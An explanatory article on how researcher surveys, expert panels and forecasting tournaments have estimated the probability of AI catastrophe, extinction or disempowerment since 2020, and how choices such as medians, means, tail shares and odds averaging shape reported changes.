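# How group estimates of AI catastrophe have changed since 2020: researcher surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

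## What group estimates of AI catastrophe measure and how they can change

Group estimates of AI catastrophe are the probabilities that groups of people, such as machine learning researchers or experienced forecasters, give for AI killing a large part of humanity, causing human extinction, or permanently ending humanity's control over its future. There are no past cases from which to calculate these probabilities, so researchers ask people who may have relevant knowledge, publish the answers, and ask again later.

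Much of the value of surveying people about AI risk comes from repeating the survey. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run several of these studies. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares the work to the surveys of expected inflation and growth that economists have run since the 1960s. He argues that policy debates already rest on beliefs about how large the risks are, but that people rarely state those beliefs, and that recording them over time would show how they change. Readers of such a record need to know which event each probability refers to and who gave it.

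### Three outcomes

A death toll is one commonly used outcome. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest in which participants made forecasts and debated them. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. At today's population, that is over 800 million people.

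AI extinction means that AI causes humans to die out. The tournament's organisers also counted any fall in the world population below 5,000, presumably so that the answer would not depend on whether a few people survived.

The surveys of machine learning researchers use a broader outcome. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Under disempowerment, people may survive, perhaps in large numbers, but they permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them.

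The same person can consistently give each outcome a different probability. Extinction is one part of "extinction or disempowerment", so it cannot be more likely than the combined outcome. It would also almost always count as AI catastrophe, because it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The exception is a decline so slow that no five-year period reaches that threshold. AI catastrophe and disempowerment overlap only in part. An AI-designed plague that kills a billion people, after which societies recover, is a catastrophe without disempowerment. Disempowerment could happen if governments and firms gradually hand decisions to machines until they cannot take them back, possibly without any deaths. Someone could therefore consistently put AI catastrophe at 5%, extinction at 0.5% and extinction or disempowerment at 8%.

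*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why extinction needs a separate argument. Because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, the argument has to show that a disaster could begin and why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent disempowerment can instead result from dependence that builds up without a decisive incident.

Many writers use the term "existential catastrophe" instead, which has no settled meaning. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects defining it as human extinction. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but grants that someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future could disagree. Two people who expect the same events might therefore give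 different probabilities, because only one counts those events as a catastrophe.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which the institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", such as a population that stays below one million for a million years. Under that definition, a future in which humanity is populous and comfortable but powerless would not count.

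Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people across most valuable work. They concluded that loose definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

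### Dates, conditions and averages

Most of these probabilities are for a catastrophe by a given date. "By 2100" covers every year until then, so a person's figure for 2100 cannot be lower than their figure for 2050. The tournament's participants forecast for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The main question in the researcher surveys has no date, though in 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years. When the date is fixed, later surveys cover less time, so "by 2100" covered 78 years in 2022 and covers 74 in 2026.

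Some forecasts are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and again if it is rapid. Multiplying each estimate by the chance of its scenario and adding the results gives an overall probability, provided the scenarios cover every possibility. A forecaster's overall estimate can therefore rise while every conditional estimate stays the same, because the forecaster has come to think rapid progress is more likely.

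Researchers usually summarize a group's answers by reporting the median (the middle answer when all are sorted) or the mean (the average). A few very high answers can pull the mean upwards.

### Who counts as an expert or a superforecaster

Studies define experts differently, and the researcher surveys define them by publication. The journal version of the survey paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), covers two rounds. In 2022 the team contacted people who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and in 2023 it expanded the list to six venues. The team acknowledges that these people are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

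The tournament's organisers instead approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and screened the volunteers. Of the 80 experts they chose, 32 specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. The "domain experts" in Hadshar's AI figures are only the AI specialists, about 30 people.

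*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a third group, 339 experts whom the institute questions repeatedly. They include AI scientists and people from industry, as well as policy researchers and economists, most of whom would not have been invited to the researcher surveys.

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered forecasting tournaments funded by the US government and identified its most accurate volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reviews that record. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the title mostly on questions about politics and economics that were resolved fairly soon. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. According to *Advancing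 Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the criteria for the label vary between studies, and some recent studies apply it to the pooled forecast of a group. In the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the two sides specialists and generalists, which is perhaps clearer.

Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part in the tournament. Williams, also writing with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

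In the 2023 collaboration, the organisers chose participants for their opinions. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), and eleven were experts worried about AI. Each group's median therefore describes that group and does not represent the view of a profession.

### Three ways a group's number can move

A group's estimate can change because its members revise their own estimates. It can also change without anyone changing their mind, if different people answer or if someone changes the question or the way of summarising the answers.

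Measuring directly how people revise their estimates requires asking the same people the same question twice. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters to the answers they had given about nine months earlier. The question was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, not catastrophe, but the same method would work for estimates of catastrophe. The researcher surveys draw a new sample each time, so they can't be used to track changes in an individual's estimates.

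When each survey uses a fresh sample, the group estimate can change because the group has changed, which is called a composition effect. Suppose a small field has seven researchers, whose private estimates of AI extinction are 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and none of them ever changes their mind. Five reply to a first survey with answers of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so the median is 10% and the mean is 13.4%. Before the second survey, the two most worried researchers move to jobs where they no longer publish, so they aren't invited. The two least worried, who ignored the first survey, reply to this one. The answers are now 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so the median has fallen to 2% and the mean to 3.8%. A newspaper could report that researchers had become much less worried, even though the three who answered both surveys gave the same estimates each time.

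Changing the question can shift estimates just as much. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower figures. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but they could still be affected.

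Published summaries can change without any new answers. The researcher surveys also ask about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team first reported that its 2022 respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2059, then changed the year to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. The institute made a larger correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its expert panel. One question had asked people to predict what the panel would later judge to be true, but the post originally treated their answers as direct forecasts of AI progress. The institute revised the text after readers pointed this out.

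Several of these changes often happen at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Their answers were far from those of the AI researchers. The paper lists likely reasons: the audience had chosen to come, it was a different population, the wording had an added qualification, people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed. The two sets of answers alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

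### The sources in order of date

Three developments in AI divide the period. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, followed in late 2024. The third development is the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and have no single starting date.

The list includes the earliest researcher survey, from 2016, as a baseline. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports how many researchers were approached.

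| When | Study | Who and how many | Outcome asked | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researcher survey | 1,634 conference authors approached | Extremely bad long-run result of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | *ARCHES* |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Researcher survey | 738 authors from two conferences | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | Grace and colleagues |
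| June to October 2022 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Williams; Hadshar |
| *November 2022* | *ChatGPT* | | | |
| April to May 2023 | Adversarial collaboration | 11 sceptics, 11 worried experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | Researcher survey | 2,778 authors from six venues | Extinction or disempowerment, with no date or within 100 years | Grace and colleagues |
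| *Late 2024* | *First reasoning models* | | | |
| Summer 2025 | Expert panel, Wave 1 | 339 experts in the panel, plus superforecasters and the public | AI's overall impact by 2040; no catastrophe question | Murphy and colleagues; Forecasting Research Institute |
| *2026* | *Agents* | | | |
| 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Expert panel, Wave 8 | 264 experts and superforecasters matched to Wave 1 | AI's overall impact by 2040, asked again | Forecasting Research Institute |
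| 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Expert panel, Wave 9 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, if AI progress is slow or rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Continuous | Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Any user; numbers vary | Among others, an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% by 2100 | Hadshar |

Some sources are hard to fit into such a list because they don't share a definition of the outcome. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, users write their own questions, so the outcome varies from one market to the next. Studies within the AI safety community and independent forecasting teams such as Samotsvety also tend to choose their own definitions. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought Samotsvety's estimates were hard to compare directly with the tournament's.

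The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the release did not influence them. The 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys were conducted before and after the release, about fourteen months apart. GPT-4, two widely signed public letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation also came between the surveys, and each could have contributed to any shift in the results. Both surveys were conducted before reasoning models were released.

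In 2026 the evidence changed while a survey was open. When Wave 8 began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR took a human expert an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised that length to three hours and six minutes. By then most of the panel's time to answer had passed, and the wave closed three days later.

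## Repeated surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks people who publish machine learning research when they expect AI to reach various milestones and how they expect it to turn out for humanity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results are available for the first three waves. The 2022 and 2023 waves ran before and after ChatGPT's release, so comparing them is the most direct way to see whether ChatGPT's first year changed researchers' estimates.

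AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's wave as a rerun of the earlier two, with almost all of the questions identical. New wording therefore can't explain most of the changes, but a change in who answered could, since each wave had a new sample.

### Recruitment and payment

The team writes individually to people who have recently published at leading venues, rather than choosing people it considers experts or letting a survey link circulate.

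In 2022 the team had to split the addresses it had collected from two conferences equally with another survey, so it emailed a randomly chosen half, and 17% of those people took part. For 2023 the team gathered about 21,800 names from six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

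Grace and colleagues began the 2023 wave by testing whether payment affected the response rate. They offered $50, or a charitable donation of the same value, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate. The team then extended the offer to everyone, including the group initially offered nothing. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the pay was generous for an academic questionnaire.

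The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on common criticisms of the survey, Grace explains that this vagueness should make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions about AI risk. Before using new questions, the team asked test respondents to think aloud while answering, to find out how they understood the wording.

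### Two kinds of catastrophe question

One question is about how "positive or negative" the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity will be. Respondents are asked to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and they divide 100% among five outcomes. These range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with a milder good outcome, a neutral one and a milder bad one in between. The survey gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst.

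The team added direct questions about extinction or disempowerment after 2016. Each respondent sees at most one of three versions. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause either outcome. In the loss-of-control version, they estimate the probability that this will happen because humans are unable to control future advanced AI systems. The 100-year version, added in 2023, is the general version with a time limit.

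A respondent with consistent views could still answer these two kinds of question differently. The long-run question has respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, whereas in the direct questions they have to allow for the chance that it never does. Extinction is also only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome in the long-run question, so a respondent might have another disaster in mind.

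Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's most serious weaknesses. In the AI Impacts post, she writes that some respondents named risks other than extinction in their comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability they gave. Reporting the result as "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore misleading.

To keep the survey short, the team sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Only about a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered the 100-year question because the software gave the rest one of the other two versions, but some readers thought the rest had skipped it. About 97% of respondents answered the long-run question that year, and 95% answered one of the three direct versions.

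Researchers were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the groups should hold similar views on average. The group asked about the next 100 years gave a median of 5%. The risk over all time can't be smaller than the risk over one century, so Grace concludes that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more.

### Results of the first three waves

The table combines figures from the journal article and the preprint by Grace and colleagues. They give only medians for the long-run question in 2016, and a dash marks the missing figures.

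| Question and measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run impact** (number answering) | – | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Extinction or disempowerment, general** (number answering) | Not asked | 149 | 1,321 |
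| Median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| **Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control** (number answering) | Not asked | 162 | 661 |
| Median | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | Not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| **Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years** (number answering) | Not asked | Not asked | 655 |
| Median | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |
| Mean | Not asked | Not asked | 14.4% |
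| **Safety research should have higher priority** (number answering) | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Share agreeing | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

Another team's survey casts slight doubt on that constant 5%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about the same five outcomes in a survey of researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report the medians as 20% for extremely good outcomes and 2% for extremely bad ones. Estimates may have dipped after 2016 and then recovered, or the result may differ because a different team's sample was used. Either way, three identical medians over seven years don't show that opinion stayed the same between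 surveys.

The 2023 wave is large enough to show how widely researchers disagreed. About 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

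Seniority made little difference. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, close to the figure for the whole sample. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in their field. On the direct extinction questions, the median answer was 5% for both academics and people in industry. It was 10% for respondents who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe.

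People who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers, with a median of 9% on the direct questions, against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. The journal article's breakdown of the long-run question shows a much larger gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because the published group sizes would then imply that almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount answered 10% or above. The four-point gap between the medians is probably more reliable.

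### What changed in the year of ChatGPT

None of the catastrophe figures rose clearly between 2022 and 2023. On the long-run question, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four and a half points between samples of this size, so the fall reflects a real difference between the two groups' answers.

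It is less clear whether researchers had become less worried about catastrophe. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell, so respondents moved probability from both ends of the scale towards the middle. Researchers who had come to think advanced AI was safer would more naturally have moved probability from the bad end to the good end. The 2023 respondents may also have differed from those in 2022, although Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample.

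The answers to the direct questions are also evidence against a large fall. The mean on the general version rose by half a point, and the mean on the loss-of-control version fell by about one point. Chance could easily produce changes of this size. A five-point fall on the general version, like the one in the long-run mean, would probably have been visible. But a change of two or three points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, because only 149 people answered that version in 2022.

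The answers suggest that catastrophe estimates were flat or slightly lower after ChatGPT's first year, even though the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in the same survey. Other beliefs that feature in arguments about catastrophe barely changed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent also gave about an even chance each time that the argument that a feedback loop in AI research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold was broadly correct.

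Most of the change in researchers' attitudes to safety since 2016 came before ChatGPT. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only two points in the following year, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The median probability given to extremely good outcomes halved by 2022 and then did not change. Comparing only 2016 with 2023 could therefore wrongly suggest that ChatGPT caused the shift.

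Respondents say how much society should prioritise safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If the field's safety efforts grew between surveys, a researcher who gave the same answer each time was in effect asking for a higher priority than before. Nearly equal percentages in two surveys could therefore hide some increase in concern.

Respondents could also support safety research without much fear of extinction. The survey defined such research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks. In 2023 the team showed half the respondents an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to the answers.

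Another set of questions, closer to the usual argument for catastrophe, summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with highly capable systems, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers rated this problem as more important, more difficult and more valuable to work on in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet researchers did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

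In 2022, 59% of respondents said that concern about future risks from AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and in 2023 the figure was 55%. The question doesn't specify which concerns or whose, so someone could give either answer and still take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

Respondents to the 2023 survey rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and more immediate problems drew the most concern. 86% said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and also 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Researchers can be very concerned about these problems and still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%.

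### The unpublished 2024 wave

The team ran another wave in 2024, but its results had not appeared by mid-2026. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum whether anyone knew of more recent surveys (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. In the FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, she described them as "coming soon", and the page still had that wording in June 2026.

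The invitation to the 2024 survey went to tens of thousands of people and included a link where those who declined could give their reasons. Only twelve did so. Grace gives no dates for the survey, so it is unclear whether respondents answered before or after the first reasoning models appeared late that year. Even if they answered afterward, they would have had only first impressions of those models, and their answers would have come well before the agents of 2026.

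Recent work has had to rely on the 2023 wave of the series. Sarma and colleagues cite no later wave in their April 2026 review, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the 2023 wave as its benchmark for what AI researchers believe. Any statement about how answers to these surveys changed in response to reasoning models or agents is therefore a guess.

Opinion may have shifted since then, though the evidence concerns policy and gives no probability of catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In October 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace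 and 38% a faster one. The questions are too different for the gap to measure a change of mind, since people can support a slowdown without thinking that it would make them most optimistic. Still, the gap suggests that the October 2023 results are a poor guide to what AI researchers think now.

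## What medians, means and tail shares each show

Between 2022 and 2023, machine learning researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean and the share of researchers answering 10% or more both fell.

Suppose ten researchers estimate the probability of AI catastrophe and give the answers in the first row of the table. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, so the tail share at that threshold is 40%. A year later, the four most worried researchers have lowered their estimates and the other six have not changed theirs. The median is still 5%, but the mean and the tail share have fallen.

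| Round | Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 | 5% | 14.4% | 40% |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 5% | 8.9% | 30% |
| A different second round | 0, 1, 1, 2, 8, 8, 10, 20, 40, 40 | 8% | 13.0% | 40% |

In the last row, the two people at 5% have moved up to 8%, and the person with the highest estimate has lowered it from 60% to 40%. The median has risen, the mean has fallen and the tail share has not changed. Someone could therefore accurately report a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which figure they chose.

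### The case for each summary

Extreme answers barely affect the median, which is the usual argument for using it. If the person at 60% in the first round had said 99%, the mean would have been 18.3%, but the median would still have been 5%. This helps when some answers are careless, but it also hides real changes among a minority. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) compares the 2016 and 2022 surveys and finds that the share of researchers giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, while the median did not change.

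The median answer may not be a common one. Grace (2022) reports in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 25% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%, 48% gave at least 10%, and only about a quarter gave something in between. It is also easy to misread a "median of 5%" as 5% of researchers expecting disaster, which would be much less worrying.

The mean is the right summary for calculating expected losses if there is no reason to trust one respondent more than another. For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, roughly the smallest that would count, each respondent's probability implies an expected number of deaths. In the first round, the average of those ten numbers is 14.4% of 800 million, or about 115 million. The median would give 40 million, because it doesn't depend on how high the high answers are.

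Means, unlike medians, can also be added across outcomes. Each respondent's five answers to the long-run question total 100%, so the five means must too, apart from rounding. In 2022 the means were 14% for extremely bad outcomes and 17% for milder bad ones, so researchers on average gave bad outcomes a 31% chance. The outcome medians that Grace and colleagues list for academics in 2023 total only 75%.

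The weakness of the mean is that a few people can account for much of it. The 9% of researchers who answered 50% or more in 2022 contributed at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean. Anyone who wrote 50% because they had no idea still counted for as much as ten people who answered 5%. The mean can be far above the median, as on one Metaculus question that has had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%.

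Tail shares count people, so they are the most direct measure of how many respondents are seriously worried. But the trend can depend on the threshold. Between the first two rounds of the example, the share at 50% or more fell from 10% to zero, while the share at 5% or more stayed at 60%. Tail shares also leave out how far people moved. With a threshold of 10%, the share changes when someone goes from 9% to 10% but not when someone goes from 10% to 60%. The 10% threshold is only a convention, and a person who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may well be seriously worried.

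### Heaping on round numbers

People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so their answers cluster on a few values, which statisticians call heaping. When the median is one of these values, many people can change their answers without moving it.

In AI Impacts' FAQ on the researcher survey, Grace considers how missing answers could have affected the median. About 5% of the 2023 respondents left before the end, and about 5% of those who remained skipped the direct extinction question. In the worst case, all of the missing people were the least worried ones, and including them would move the median for that question to the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median.

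At the edge of a heap, the opposite happens. In the example's first round, if both people at 5% moved to 10%, the median would double to 10% while the mean rose by only one point, to 15.4%. The three direct questions in 2023 came close to such an edge:

| Version of the question, 2023 | Share at 10% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| General | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
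| Loss of control | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |

The tail share rises six points from the first version to the second, while the median stays at 5%. From the second to the third, the tail share rises four points and the median doubles to 10%. If these had been three successive years of one survey, someone who looked only at the medians would have concluded that nothing happened and then that concern suddenly doubled, even though the means and tail shares rose fairly steadily.

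This probably explains part of an odd result from 2022. The median for the loss-of-control version of the question was double that of the general version, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Grace suggested that this might have happened because different people answered each version and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Heaping can't be the whole explanation, because the mean was also higher for the loss-of-control version in both 2022 and 2023. Describing a specific danger may have made it seem more likely.

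Because of heaping, the exact wording of a threshold also matters. In the first round of the example, 40% of people gave "at least 10%" but only 30% gave "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same 2023 figures. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the loss-of-control version, its median would have been above 10%.

### Averaging the odds

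Forecasters often prefer another summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. To combine *n* forecasts, multiply their odds together and take the *n*th root:

pooled odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

The pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and their product is 1/891. The square root of that product gives pooled odds of about 1/29.85, or a probability of 3.2%. The ordinary mean of the two forecasts is 5.5%.

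The mean and the geometric mean of odds differ most when some answers are very small. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. Making the lower forecast ten times smaller reduces the mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the forecaster who said 0.1% had good reason to be that confident, the mean loses most of what they knew.

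Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. It was more accurate than both the mean and the median in the two large tests he knew of. It also gives the same result whether the group combines its forecasts before or after accounting for new evidence. For example, if a discovery should double everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. Sevilla adds that giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records seems to matter much more than the choice of average.

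These accuracy tests can only use questions that have been resolved, and no question about AI catastrophe by 2100 has been. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also makes a reasonable case for the ordinary mean. It gives the example of hearing 1% from one expert and 10% from another, with no idea which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is 5.5%. Sevilla similarly recommends the mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. The choice therefore depends on whether the forecasters have different evidence or incompatible theories. Disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to come at least partly from incompatible theories, so a report shouldn't give only the geometric mean of odds.

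A single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole group's estimate 0%, whatever everyone else said, because its odds are zero and so the product of the odds is zero. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* notes that a few experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction a probability of exactly 0, and suggests they may have meant only that it was very low.

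Analysts can replace the zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on which number they choose. The table shows this for the example's ten first-round answers.

| Number used in place of 0% | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| 0.0001% | 2.6% | 14.4% |

Only one in ten answers here is zero. If a quarter were zero, as on the long-run question in 2022, making the value that replaces them ten times smaller would cut the pooled odds by about 44%. Adamczewski considers the choice too subjective for a headline result. He uses the median in his own analysis of when researchers expect advanced AI, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

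### Whether "5%" means 5%

All of these calculations treat the answers as probabilities. One objection is that many respondents rarely think in probabilities, and may write 5% to mean "small but not negligible" when something like 0.01% would be closer to what they believe. The experiment in which rewording the question drastically cut the public's estimates makes the objection more plausible.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. If 5% stands for less than 1%, it is also unclear what 10% or 50% stands for, and it would be strange if many people sincerely believed the risk was above 10% but hardly anyone believed it was near 5%. She adds that the rewording effect has been seen only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.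 If thinking about other rare events usually made people cut their estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower figures, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

The first two points are strong evidence against a simple rounding error. The last is weaker, since worry about AI risk may be what leads people to think a lot about it. Her reply also doesn't fully answer one version of the objection, in which a respondent has no number in mind, feels that 1% sounds dismissive and 10% sounds alarmed, and settles on 5%. The 2023 medians were 5% both for the next 100 years and for all time, which fits this explanation but also fits the view that most of the risk falls within this century.

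Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their answers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the questions don't specify how extinction would happen. Grace describes the answers as rough estimates but argues that they are still useful for showing that AI researchers don't generally dismiss the risk.

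That more modest claim holds even if "5%" is only a label. Comparisons over time would also remain mostly valid if people kept using the label in the same way, because a move from 5% to 10% would still mean more concern. Calculations of expected deaths would be less reliable, because they need the number to be right. Grace concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean, but the geometric mean of odds depends heavily on those answers.

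### What a report of change should publish

Publishing every anonymised answer from both rounds, as Grace's team does for its surveys, is best because readers can then calculate whatever summary they need. Most readers won't do this, so the report should also show how the answers are spread. Sevilla suggests giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts. Adamczewski recommends showing the range containing the middle half of responses, and is far more confident about this than about his choice of average.

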